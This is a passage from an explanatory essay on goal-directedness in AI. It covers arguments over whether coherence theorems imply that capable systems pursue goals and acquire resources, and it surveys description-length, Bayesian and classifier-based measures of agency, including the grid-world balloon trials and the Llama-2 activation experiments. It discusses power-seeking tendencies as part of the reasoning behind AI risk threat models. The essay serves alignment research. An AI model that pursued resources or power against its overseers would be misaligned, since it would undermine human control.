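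The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Shah's essay and also accepted its core argument, with two reservations. She thinks that Yudkowsky meant something conditional: *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. Shah's robot is no counterexample to that claim, but neither can the claim show that any system is goal-directed. She agrees that without further constraints it is vacuous, and takes the lesson to be that researchers should look for better assumptions. (She has since proposed a formal definition of her own, based on description length.)

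Her other reservation is that we may need goal-directed systems. Protecting the world from dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans, and she regards the ability to make them as goal-directed almost by definition. Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it plans routes without gathering resources for itself. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works within a model its designers supplied, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world, and any good enough model will imply that resources are useful. This seems right about the model, but a system can represent resources as useful without acquiring them, unless it also has something to use them for.

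### A pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace of AI Impacts objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, when the important question is what is likely. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. She also denies that a system is coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits what it does. She thinks coherence depends on the system's actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour.

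In her example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a membership that excludes the morning classes. An observer could explain this by supposing that the program likes agreeing to offers. But if it in fact prefers its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these preferences differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and competition may favour more coherent systems.

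Grace expects changes that make a system more coherent to leave it much as it was. An agent that wavers between valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and at fifteen is more likely to settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, than to come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less effort and more effectively pursue what it already wanted. If this is typical, more coherence will usually make behaviour look more goal-directed, and very few systems will turn themselves into twitching robots.

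According to AI Impacts, a system will correct its own inconsistent preferences only if roughly four conditions hold. It must be able to detect the inconsistency. The likely losses must be large enough to make fixing it a priority. The system must treat those losses as a reason to change, rather than infer that losing money is good because each trade seemed good. And it must be able to alter its own preferences. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and she notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

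In the comments on Grace's AI Impacts post, Shah replied that she had started from a system that already cares about things. Grace then distinguished systems that *weakly* have goals, because outcomes affect their decisions in some way, from systems that *strongly* have goals and pursue them consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence gives a system with weak goals some reason to develop strong ones, but he doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. He thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cared about anything. Grace's argument survives this exchange, but only for systems that already have some preferences about outcomes.

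Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a deeper difficulty in the same AI Impacts discussion: nobody can yet say what it means for a real system to be a coherent expected-utility maximiser. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. Health points are related to health, and we could prove theorems about them, but trying to maximise them would not help an engineer design an artificial liver. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but her tentative account of what counts as a preference refers to the behaviour it tends to produce. Ngo argued that this leaves her open to Shah's objection again.

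Grace gives an example of a difference that present behaviour doesn't reveal. Two cars are parked, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. This shows that internal conflict can be real and can affect later behaviour. But we can recognise the conflict in the car because we already know what it is for a person to want something, and it is much less clear what the equivalent would be inside a neural network.

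### Which outcomes, and which preferences?

Ngo had already questioned whether coherence applies to real behaviour in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns hypothetical preferences at a single moment. Real behaviour is a series of choices over time, so applying the theorem to it requires deciding what counts as an outcome. Ngo considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at an instant, the traveller has spent $150 to end up back where they started. If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may just have wanted a round trip.

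Restricting outcomes to momentary states would exclude some reasonable goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and nobody could tell from the state of the world at a single moment whether that had happened. Even with the restriction, an agent's choices need not conflict. The traveller who returns is slightly older and has new memories, and no coherence theorem requires an agent to ignore such differences. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, which is at least openly subjective. He has since lost confidence in his two definitions, though not in the broad argument.

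If the traveller says that the sunburn makes no difference to her, the $150 is good evidence of a mistake. Ngo's examples show that we have to know which differences matter to an agent before we can call its choices inconsistent. We can often guess this for a human traveller, but the argument from intelligence alone gives us no basis for guessing.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged a different step in 2023, arguing that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links expected utility to the four axioms and is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are about exploitation, but they rely on further assumptions, and Thornley doubts those used to argue for completeness.

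Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it may still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar, even though it prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. Its preferences then have a gap, which violates completeness. Someone might get it to trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, leaving it a dollar poorer.

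The agent can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Defenders of the money pump reply that a rational agent should consider only the options still open to it, and the egg with the dollar is no longer one of them. Even if they are right about rationality, the argument about AI depends on a prediction about how capable systems will behave, and a capable system could remember what it had turned down and follow the rule. Shah pointed out that agents immune to money pumps provably have no cyclic preferences. Thornley accepted this, but having no cycles is a much weaker condition than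 maximising expected utility.

Thornley holds that an agent with incomplete preferences cannot be represented as maximising expected utility, whereas Shah holds that any agent can. These claims are compatible because Thornley starts from what the agent prefers among fixed options, while Shah starts from what the agent does and lets the observer choose what the utility function is about.

### The missing premise

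The objection shows that we can't infer that a system pursues goals, and is therefore dangerous, just because it is very capable and nobody can exploit it. It doesn't refute the claim that a system which already cares about outcomes has some reason to pursue them more consistently, and it doesn't show that capable systems will lack goals.

To restore the argument, a defender has to add that capable systems will care about outcomes in the world that we can describe without mentioning the systems' own acts or exact histories. More resources and continued operation must also help bring those outcomes about. A preference for having more money in a bank account qualifies, unlike a preference for twitching at random.

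The most promising support for this premise is how people build AI systems. Reinforcement learning often grades a system on later results, so training will tend to eliminate a strategy that spends resources going round in circles, because it scores badly. A system could in principle value the circles for their own sake, but ordinary training does not encourage that preference. Shah himself became more inclined to expect goal-directed AI when he came to think that deep reinforcement learning might be enough to produce very capable systems, though he still thought it unclear whether such training leads to goals.

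## How can description length tell a goal from a restatement of the behaviour?

A trivial goal has to contain the behaviour it rewards. If a twitching robot's goal is to make exactly the movements it makes, stating the goal requires listing those movements. The goal "win at chess" is far shorter than a list of the right moves for every position, which would be too long to write out. The proposal to prefer short descriptions relies on this difference in length, measured in bits.

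### Bits and shortest programs

A *description length* is the number of bits it takes to write something down in a fixed language. One bit specifies a choice between two possibilities, so choosing one of four directions takes 2 bits, and choosing one of 100 rooms takes 7 (log₂ 100, rounded up).

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a small K because a one-line program can print it. K is almost certainly close to a million bits for a record of a million coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

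No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. The short program would then describe that string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a program that prints a string proves that K is at most that program's length, but it is rarely possible to prove that no shorter program exists.

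### Two-part codes and Bayes' rule

Few hypotheses fit the data exactly. A *two-part code* allows for this by first describing a hypothesis H and then describing whatever H leaves open about the data D:

total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

A vague hypothesis makes the first part short and the second part long. A hypothesis that lists every observation does the reverse.

The shortest total also picks out the most probable hypothesis, given a certain starting assumption. An efficient code uses −log₂ P bits for an event of probability P, so an event with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit, 2^−L(H). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of the data if H is true, which is 2^−L(D | H). The result is

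P(H | D) ∝ 2^−(L(H) + L(D | H))

so a hypothesis whose total is 10 bits longer than a rival's is about a thousand times less probable. The starting probabilities must not add up to more than 1. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* gives the usual way to ensure this, which is to require that no valid program is the beginning of another. Orseau and colleagues give each device description a weight of this kind when they use Bayes' rule to compare devices with agents.

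Bayes' rule works with any prior, so it doesn't by itself favour simplicity or prove that short hypotheses are more likely to be true.

### A maze of 100 cells

Consider a maze of 100 cells with exactly one route between any two of them. A system in the maze moves up, down, left or right, and its move depends only on the cell it is in. An observer who has a map of the maze can describe the system with a table that lists its move for each cell. Each of the 100 entries takes 2 bits, so the table takes 200 bits.

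Now suppose that every move is the first step on the route to cell 37. (The run ends there, so the table can say "up" for cell 37 by convention.) The goal "reach cell 37" takes 7 bits to specify, because it is one of 100 cells. The agent description also needs a *planner*, which turns a goal into a policy. Here the planner finds the route to the target and takes the first step. Because there is only one route from each cell, the goal and the planner together determine every move.

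If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the table is the shorter description in a maze this small. But the planner doesn't get longer as the maze grows, so from 505 cells upwards the goal and planner together are shorter than the table. With 10,000 cells, the table takes 20,000 bits, compared with 14 for the goal and 1,000 for the planner.

The description lengths also depend on whether the observer already has the map. About 5.7 × 10⁴² mazes of this kind fit on a ten-by-ten grid, so an agent description that had to include the map would need another 142 bits. If the system never walks into a wall, an observer who has the map can also shorten the table by numbering only the open directions in each cell. This reduces the table from 200 bits to at most 99.

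The system need not be perfect. If it takes the wrong direction in 10 of the 100 cells, the second part of the code has to list the exceptions. This takes about 7 bits for the number of exceptions, 44 for their locations, and 16 for the wrong move the system makes in each. With the goal, this comes to 74 bits plus the planner.

If the table is filled in by tossing coins instead, any given target will agree with about 25 of the entries by chance. Describing the other 75 takes about 197 bits, so the goal saves nothing.

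A third system always goes up, so it spends most of its time pushing against a wall. Its device description, "always go up", is very short. No target cell fits this behaviour, and neither does the goal of getting as high as possible, because reaching the top of a maze often requires going sideways or down. The goal of going up as often as possible fits, but it is the device description plus an instruction to maximise.

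### What a short goal is evidence of

With a fixed planner and a fixed rule for breaking ties, each goal leads to one policy. Goals of *k* bits can therefore account for at most 2^k policies. The small maze has 2²⁰⁰ possible tables, and all the goals of up to 20 bits account for fewer than 2²¹ of them. A table filled in by tossing coins would fit one of those goals with a probability below 2^−179. An observer who finds a 7-bit target that fits every cell can safely conclude that the fit is not due to chance.

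But the same argument applies to "always go up", which is just as unlikely to come from coin tosses. A short description that fits is evidence of a pattern, but not every pattern is a goal. The agent description shows that a system is goal-directed only if it does better than the *shortest* device description, and a table of moves is often not the shortest.

### Why length alone cannot separate them

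Let K(π) be the length of the shortest program for a policy π, and let A(π) be the length of the shortest goal from which a fixed, general-purpose planner produces π. Two short arguments show that these lengths are always close.

First, any program for the policy can be turned into a trivial goal by adding an instruction to reward the system for doing what the program outputs. If this instruction takes *a* bits, then

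A(π) ≤ K(π) + a.

Second, an agent description is itself a program for the behaviour, because anyone can run the planner on the goal and read off the moves. If the planner takes *b* bits, then

K(π) ≤ A(π) + b.

Orseau and colleagues make this second point about their own framework, in which describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the length of an interpreter for agents.

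In the maze with 10,000 cells, the shortest device description is therefore a program of about 1,014 bits that contains the planner and the number of the target cell, rather than the 20,000-bit table. The goal is 1,000 bits shorter than this program only because its length doesn't include the planner. If the agent description has to include the planner, the two descriptions are about the same length.

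The same is true of systems that play Go. The goal of winning gives a much shorter description than a device description that lists all the numbers in a trained network. But if the network learned only by playing against itself, a program could also be much shorter than that list. It would contain the rules of Go, the training procedure and the starting value for the random numbers, and it would retrain the network from scratch and then output its moves. This program is a device description because it maps inputs to outputs, but it also contains the goal of winning and a way of pursuing it.

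Nobody could use that program to predict the next move in a game, because the training would take far too long. This suggests measuring a description by its computing time as well as its length. The first inequality still roughly holds, because rewarding a system for following a program takes little more time than running the program. The second can fail by a wide margin, because a slow planner's running time now counts against any device description that contains it. The device description that scores best on time and length together may then be a long list of numbers that is fast to use, and the goal can be much shorter than that list.

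Orseau and colleagues consider a prior of this kind, called the *speed prior*, and find that it creates the opposite problem. It penalises devices for their computation but doesn't penalise agents for their planning, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for each bit of the goal, which gives a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^−2ℓ. They offer this only as an example, and a different penalty would move the line between agents and devices.

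Another option is to limit what counts as a device. In their experiments, the system moves about a grid, and a device's move may depend only on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four possible moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations, and a table listing a move for each takes 48 bits. Such a device can't contain a planner, so comparing it with an agent is meaningful. But the comparison can only show that a goal explains the behaviour better than a simple reflex does, not that it does better than every mechanism.

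### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes to measure how much better a purpose describes a system than a procedure does. An agent's *telos* is the complexity of its behaviour, plus a constant, minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that the behaviour maximises. The constant is the description length added by turning a behaviour into a trivial goal, so a system has a telos of about zero if its behaviour maximises no utility function simpler than the trivial one.

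A utility function that is always 0 would ruin this measure, because it is extremely short and every behaviour maximises it. The essay therefore adds a *specification complexity*, the number of bits needed to pick out the actual behaviour from all those that maximise the function. For the function that is always 0, this is nearly the whole complexity of the behaviour. In the small maze, a constant utility function would leave another 200 bits needed to specify which of the 2²⁰⁰ tables the system follows. Specification complexity corresponds to the second part of a two-part code.

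The essay's example of high telos is an imaginary AI that maximises the number of paperclips. Its behaviour would be enormously complex, because it would respond to every obstacle, while a program that recognises paperclips is fairly short. A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because the goal of answering every sum correctly is as complex as the calculator's behaviour. Humans are in between, according to the essay, because even the simplest utility function that fits them is not much shorter than a list of the habits that evolution gave them.

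The telos margin seems to escape the limit on length, since the paperclip maker's goal is supposed to be vastly shorter than its behaviour. This is possible because the planner is not a program. The utility function has to make the behaviour optimal for an agent that predicts its surroundings by *Solomonoff induction*, which averages the predictions of all possible programs, giving simpler programs more weight. No computer can do this exactly, so nobody can run the planner to turn the goal back into a program for the behaviour.

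A real paperclip maker would not predict its surroundings perfectly, so it would sometimes act differently from the ideal agent. "Maximise paperclips" would not fit its behaviour exactly, and the simplest utility function that did fit might have to list the maker's mistakes. The essay's conclusion about the paperclip maker depends on that list being short.

### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy's definition does not require a system to be perfect. It asks how hard it would be to do as well as the system does. *PreDCA*, a summary of one of her talks, gives this formula for how well a program G serves a utility function U:

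g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G\*) ]

- G\* is the policy that the program G actually follows.
- ⌈G⌉ is the boundary between G and the rest of the world, across which its inputs and outputs pass.
- π is a policy drawn at random from those that could have run inside that boundary.
- U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility the world would have if π ran there instead.
- Pr is the probability that the random policy would do at least as well as G.

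If one random policy in 1,024 would do at least as well, g is 10 bits. The degree to which G is an agent with the utility function U is then

g(G | U) − K(U)

which rewards success and charges for the complexity of the goal. The same quantity says how likely G is to have one utility function rather than another, since the probability of U is proportional to 2^(g(G | U) − K(U)). *PreDCA* gives the example of a piece of furniture that is perfect at being exactly as it is. Its g is high, but a utility function that describes it exactly is so long that K(U) cancels the gain. A constant utility function fails for another reason, because every policy does equally well by it and g is 0.

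The result depends heavily on how the random policies are drawn. If every table of moves in the small maze is equally likely, the system that always goes up looks like a strong agent, because only one table in 2²⁰⁰ goes up as often. That makes g 200 bits, while the goal of going up takes only a few bits to describe. Kosoy avoids this in related definitions by drawing policies from a simplicity prior. If "always go up" takes 5 bits to describe, it has at least a 1 in 32 chance of being drawn, so g is at most 5 bits, and subtracting the description length of the goal leaves little or nothing.

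The target-seeker in the large maze does better. Its shortest program takes about 1,014 bits, so g can be at most about 1,014. Subtracting 14 bits for the goal leaves at most about 1,000, the length of the planner. Program length again sets the limit, but here the limit makes sense. Kosoy suggests reading her measure as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency, and in the maze those are the bits that find the route.

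In general, Kosoy's scores have no upper limit. For an agent that might face any environment a program can produce, no program acts perfectly, and scores can keep rising as policies improve. Only a policy that no computer could follow could get a perfect score.

An earlier version of her definition also deals with trivial *beliefs*. An observer can make any behaviour look optimal by assuming that the system expects a catastrophe if it does anything else. Under that version, a policy scores *g* only if every policy that does at least as well has a complexity of at least K(U) + D + g, where D measures how far the assumed beliefs depart from a simplicity prior. Adding D to K(U) penalises complicated beliefs in the same way as complicated goals.

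Kosoy has also proposed adding a penalty for time and memory to a program's length. The penalty depends on the logarithm of the time, so trying all 2^n strings of *n* bits adds about as much as writing one of them down. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, the time penalty for a short program that searched all of the roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess would be about 400 bits. If each doubling added enough bits, a long, fast program such as a trained network would have a lower total than the short program for equally good play, and the gap between the total for the play and the total for the goal would widen.

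A high score does not uniquely determine the goal. In *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions, the functions must be essentially the same. She later accepted that this is false as stated. If we change a utility function to 0 after some action that the policy never takes, the policy is still ideal.

### A different claim about description length

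In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) proved a result in which an agent's actions shorten the description of the world. This sounds like the proposal to prefer short goals, but that proposal compares descriptions of a system.

An observer can turn any utility function into a code that gives shorter descriptions to states of the world with higher utility. Suppose a room can be at 18, 19, 20, 21 or 22 degrees, and its utility is minus the distance from 20. If the probability of each temperature in the code halves with every degree away from 20, describing a room at 20 degrees takes about 1.3 bits and describing one at 18 takes about 3.3. Heating the room from 18 to 20 degrees raises the utility by 2 and shortens the description by 2 bits. In general, the code gives each state a probability proportional to exp(α*u*), where *u* is the state's utility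 and α is any positive number. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the expected length of the description.

The expected description length is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the world's state plus a measure of how far the actual probabilities of states differ from those the code is based on. If the entropy is fixed, a utility maximiser is a system that makes the world resemble a particular model as closely as possible.

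In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader objected that the shortening may be tiny. Suppose a state of the world takes 100 bits to describe, and someone dislikes a random quarter of the states and likes the rest equally. Getting the world into a state they like shortens the description only to 99.58 bits. Another reader asked how the result could hold for a utility with no upper limit, such as the number of paperclips, when no description can be shorter than 0 bits. Wentworth replied that every state may then need infinitely many bits, but that we can still say how many more bits one state needs than another.

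The result doesn't help with the ghost-in-the-machine problem because it holds for every utility function, including trivial ones. The goal of producing one exact history, for example, corresponds to a code that gives that history a very short description. To rule out such goals, we would still have to require the code itself to be simple.

### Which language?

All these lengths depend on the language used for the description. Suppose one language has a built-in command for going to a cell, and another has a built-in name for one particular table of moves generated by coin tosses. In the first language, the target-seeker in the small maze takes about 7 bits to describe and the coin-tossed table takes 200. In the second, the coin-tossed table takes a few bits and the target-seeker takes 200, because listing its moves in a table takes fewer bits than describing a planner.

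The standard reply is that the choice of language changes lengths only by a bounded amount. A description in one language can be turned into a description in another by adding a translator, so switching languages lengthens an object's shortest description by at most the length of the translator. The translator is the same for every object, so this matters little for a behaviour that takes millions of bits to describe.

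The reply is much weaker when we compare goals with devices. The description of a goal and the shortest description of a device also differ in length by only a bounded amount, unless computing time counts or the class of devices is limited. Changing the language can therefore shift the lengths enough to reverse the comparison. Kosoy's measure is less affected, because a sufficiently high score will remain high in any other language, but the verdict on a system with a modest score can still depend on the language.

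We can't dismiss the second language just because it seems contrived. In that language, a route planner is what seems contrived, since it takes 1,000 bits to define, while the coin-tossed table takes only 200 bits in the first language. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* gives a less artificial example, in which an observer who thinks in terms of Newton's physics watches an agent whose goals concern quantum mechanics. A goal that is ordinary in quantum terms might look to the observer like a strong preference for very particular arrangements of matter, which happen to be quantum computers.

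An observer can reduce the problem by choosing the language before looking at the behaviour. Any language has at most 2^k descriptions of *k* bits, so a table filled in by coin tosses is still very unlikely to have a short one. If the observer chooses the language afterwards, even a random table can have a short description, because the language can include a one-word name for whatever the system did.

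## What happens when the two kinds of description compete for the same behaviour?

Orseau and colleagues developed a way to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. An observer records what the system does, works out how well each kind of description would have predicted it, and applies Bayes' rule. They tried this on an object moving around a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons.

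### Averaging over devices and over goals

The observer doesn't have to guess which device or which goal is the right one. A *mixture* averages the predictions of many devices, each with its own prior weight:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x)

Here *x* is the sequence of inputs, *y* is the sequence of outputs, d(y | x) is the probability that device *d* gives to those outputs, and w_d is the device's weight. A second mixture, M_g, does the same for agents with different goals. If the observer starts with equal odds on the two mixtures, Bayes' rule gives

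P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)).

In the grid, the device mixture learns separately for each of the 24 situations, where a situation is a combination of the last move and the cell ahead. The first time a situation comes up, the mixture gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the system makes the same move the first six times, the mixture gives that move a probability of 7/10 the seventh time.

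The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the observer uses a map of the grid to work out the best moves from every cell. Because the observer doesn't know the agent's error rate ε, the mixture averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If a goal has only one best move at each step and the system makes that move at all T steps, the goal gives the run a probability of 1/(T + 1).

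### The grid-world trials

Orseau and colleagues score each mixture by its *negative log likelihood*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the moves the system made. A lower score is better, and a difference of 1 between the scores changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. Giving four possible moves equal probability adds 1.39 to the score at each step.

| What the object did | Device | Agent | Odds |
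|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Over 30 million to 1 for a device |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
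| The same run, if agents cannot change goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | About a trillion to 1 for a device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

(For the wall-follower, the paper gives log odds of 17.24, although the two scores differ by 25.46. The table uses the smaller figure.)

Most of these results match what a person watching the object would say. But the inefficient route to a balloon produced stronger evidence for an agent than the direct one, probably because longer runs provide more data. Over 66 steps the devices did only slightly better than blind guessing, which would have scored 91.5, so even a goal that fitted the moves loosely could accumulate a large advantage over them. The odds therefore measure how confident the observer should be that the agent mixture predicts better, not how well the system pursues its goal.

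The random run shows a different limitation. Blind guessing would have scored 138.6, which is better than either mixture, yet the calculation gives a 92% probability that the object is a device. The calculation can't reject both mixtures, because Orseau and colleagues assume that one of the two explains every run. An observer who looked only at the 92% would not see that both explanations were poor.

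The run with a change of goal needed an extra rule, under which the agent has a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step *t* of dropping its current goal and drawing a new one. The resulting penalty is small for occasional changes and large for frequent ones. At step 20, a switch to a particular goal adds about 4.4 to the penalty, roughly as much as guessing three moves blindly, so there would be no advantage in describing a system as an agent if it seemed to change its mind every three steps. The rule is reasonable, since people do change their minds, but it changed the result from a trillion to one in favour of a device to 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. Orseau and colleagues did not let the devices switch between tables of responses in a similar way.

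The object had no hidden goal, because the experimenter could make it follow any chosen sequence of moves. The trials therefore show that the method sorts runs roughly as a person would, but they can't show that it correctly identifies what produced those runs.

### What the results depend on

The agents in one mixture have a map of the whole grid, while the devices in the other register only the cell in front of them. Suppose a clockwork toy replayed a fixed list of moves that happened to lead straight to a balloon. Its run would look exactly like the second one in the table, so the calculation would give odds of 940 to 1 that the toy was an agent. A device that stored a list of moves would predict the toy perfectly, but the mixture included no such device.

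The choice of goals matters as much. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that someone might say the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls", but they argue that it no longer seems like an agent once we know the simple rule it follows. The rule is a good description, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the calculation never compared it with the rule and showed only that the object was not heading for a balloon.

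Choosing four goals by hand also excluded trivial goals. The paper's general definition would allow them, because its utility functions may depend on the whole history, including the system's own outputs. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose a system running in circles makes 24 moves, meets four situations six times each, and always responds to a given situation in the same way. The device mixture gives each situation's sequence of six responses a probability of 1/84, so it gives the whole run a probability of about 1 in 50 million.

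We can now add a trivial goal for each of the 4²⁴ possible device tables. Each goal rewards the system for following its table, and we divide half of the agents' prior weight equally among these goals. One table in 256 contains the four observed responses. The goal for each of these matching tables gives the run a probability of 1/25, so together they contribute 1/2 × 1/256 × 1/25, or 1 in 12,800. The odds are now about 3,900 to 1 that a system running in circles is an agent.

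The agents win by this much because they have a single error rate for the whole run, whereas the devices have to learn how reliable the system is in each situation. Giving each device a single error rate too would correct this, but then every device would have a trivial goal that made exactly the same predictions. Since those goals hold half of the agents' weight, the odds in favour of a device could never exceed 2 to 1, whatever the system did. A simplicity prior would not solve this, because the description of a trivial goal is only slightly longer than that of the device it copies.

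McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a more general result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They let the observer choose both the system's goal, which is to make some success event as likely as possible, and the surroundings that the system supposedly believes it is in. For any deterministic policy, there is a choice of goal and beliefs that makes it the only best policy. In the simplest version, the system believes that any departure from what it actually does would permanently destroy its chance of success.

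Every deterministic system behaves like an agent of some kind, so an observer cannot identify agents by looking for some special behaviour. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for the Bayesian approach of the 2018 test. They also insist that mechanical and goal-based descriptions are not competing hypotheses, because both can be true of the same system.

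Bayes' rule treats "agent" and "device" as exclusive alternatives, but anything that pursues a balloon is also a mechanism that turns inputs into outputs, so the test's probability makes more sense as a comparison between two ways of predicting the system. The theorem is then less of a problem, because a goal that fits perfectly may still have a tiny prior weight. But the observer has to justify the weights, and McGregor and colleagues don't offer any. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real system's behaviour by saying the system believes it must act exactly as it does, and they suspect that limits on what a system can compute may help to pick out better explanations.

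### Charging for computing time

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which charges for computing time as well as length, in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a simple variant. It gives a program of length ℓ that runs for *t* steps a weight of

2^−ℓ / t

so every doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of length. Outputs that no program can produce within *t* steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

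Such a prior can make everything look like an agent if it doesn't count planning time. Suppose a device has length ℓ and takes *t* steps, and that turning it into a trivial goal, which only restates its behaviour, adds *a* bits. The device's weight is 2^−ℓ/t, while the trivial goal's weight is 2^−(ℓ+a), because its planning time isn't counted. The trivial goal has the larger weight whenever *t* is above 2^a. If *a* is 10, this is true for any device that runs for more than 1,024 steps.

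If we double the penalty for each bit of the goal, as Orseau and colleagues suggest, the trivial goal's weight falls to 2^−2(ℓ+a), and it beats the device only if *t* is above 2^(ℓ+2a). For a 100-bit device, that would take more than 2¹²⁰ steps. The penalty on a real goal of 14 bits grows by only 14 bits, so the correction falls most heavily on the goals it is meant to exclude.

But this depends on which speed prior the observer uses. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a weight of 2^−2ℓ/t, which already doubles the penalty for a device's length. Doubling the penalty for a goal's length then only makes the two penalties equal. With *a* at 10, a trivial goal would still score better than any device that ran for more than about a million steps. It might be better to penalise agents for the time they spend planning, since following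 a trivial goal takes about as long as running the device it copies.

Nobody has tried the correction on the balloon runs. Orseau and colleagues used small, fixed sets of devices and goals there, and the speed prior would be hard to use in practice. Filan and colleagues prove that computing their version takes more than polynomial time, so the work grows faster than any fixed power of the data's length.

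### Drawing goals at random

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replaced the hand-picked goals with random ones. They generate policies in three ways:

- by choosing a policy at random from all possible policies;
- by giving every transition between states a random reward, then finding a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards;
- by giving only some transitions a random reward and the rest almost none, then finding a good policy for those *sparse* rewards.

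A policy's goal-directedness is a ratio, such as

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policy).

With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. If one of them turned up once in every 10,000 draws of random rewards, its G would be about 105. Sparse rewards are a rough substitute for simple goals, because listing a few rewards takes less information than listing hundreds.

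The ratio gives trivial goals little influence but doesn't exclude them. Every policy is best for some trivial reward function, so the ratio depends on the share of all reward functions for which the policy is best. If a system optimised only its next reward, each action would be equally likely to be best and every policy would have a G of 1. Policies differ in G only because planning ahead leads systems with different rewards to behave in similar ways, for example by passing through a state from which they can reach many others.

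Computing these probabilities directly would be very slow, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from two of the three sources. It learns to estimate the probability *p* that a policy came from the more goal-directed source. G is then p/(1 − p), so a *p* of 0.9 gives a G of 9.

In 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, the classifiers' most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in one state forever. The next most useful was how many other states it could reach directly from the ones it passed through. Policies made for random rewards tended to stay put less and keep more options open, which fits earlier theoretical work on why optimal policies tend to seek power. The classifiers could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every transition. There was little to detect in less structured environments.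 When actions led to random states with random probabilities, 10,000 reward functions produced almost 10,000 different optimal policies, and the most common one appeared at most three times.

A harder test used Taxi, a standard simulation in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and take them to the right place. The classifiers learned to separate the policies in their training data. Xu and Rivera then took policies trained to drive the taxi and changed 70 to 80 of their actions at random, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers' ratings stayed about the same even though the taxi had stopped delivering passengers, which makes them a poor measure of whether the taxi has a goal. The classifiers seemed to be responding to something else, such as how often a policy leaves the taxi where it is.

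Xu and Rivera then trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, further on mathematical problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every token (a word or part of a word), and others from their errors on only one random token in each text (sparse training). Xu and Rivera used a classifier to predict a model's kind of training from its *activations*, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. The classifier was over 70% accurate on a different set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per text between the other two kinds. It also classed a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to match preferences between answers, as sparsely trained about 66% of the time.

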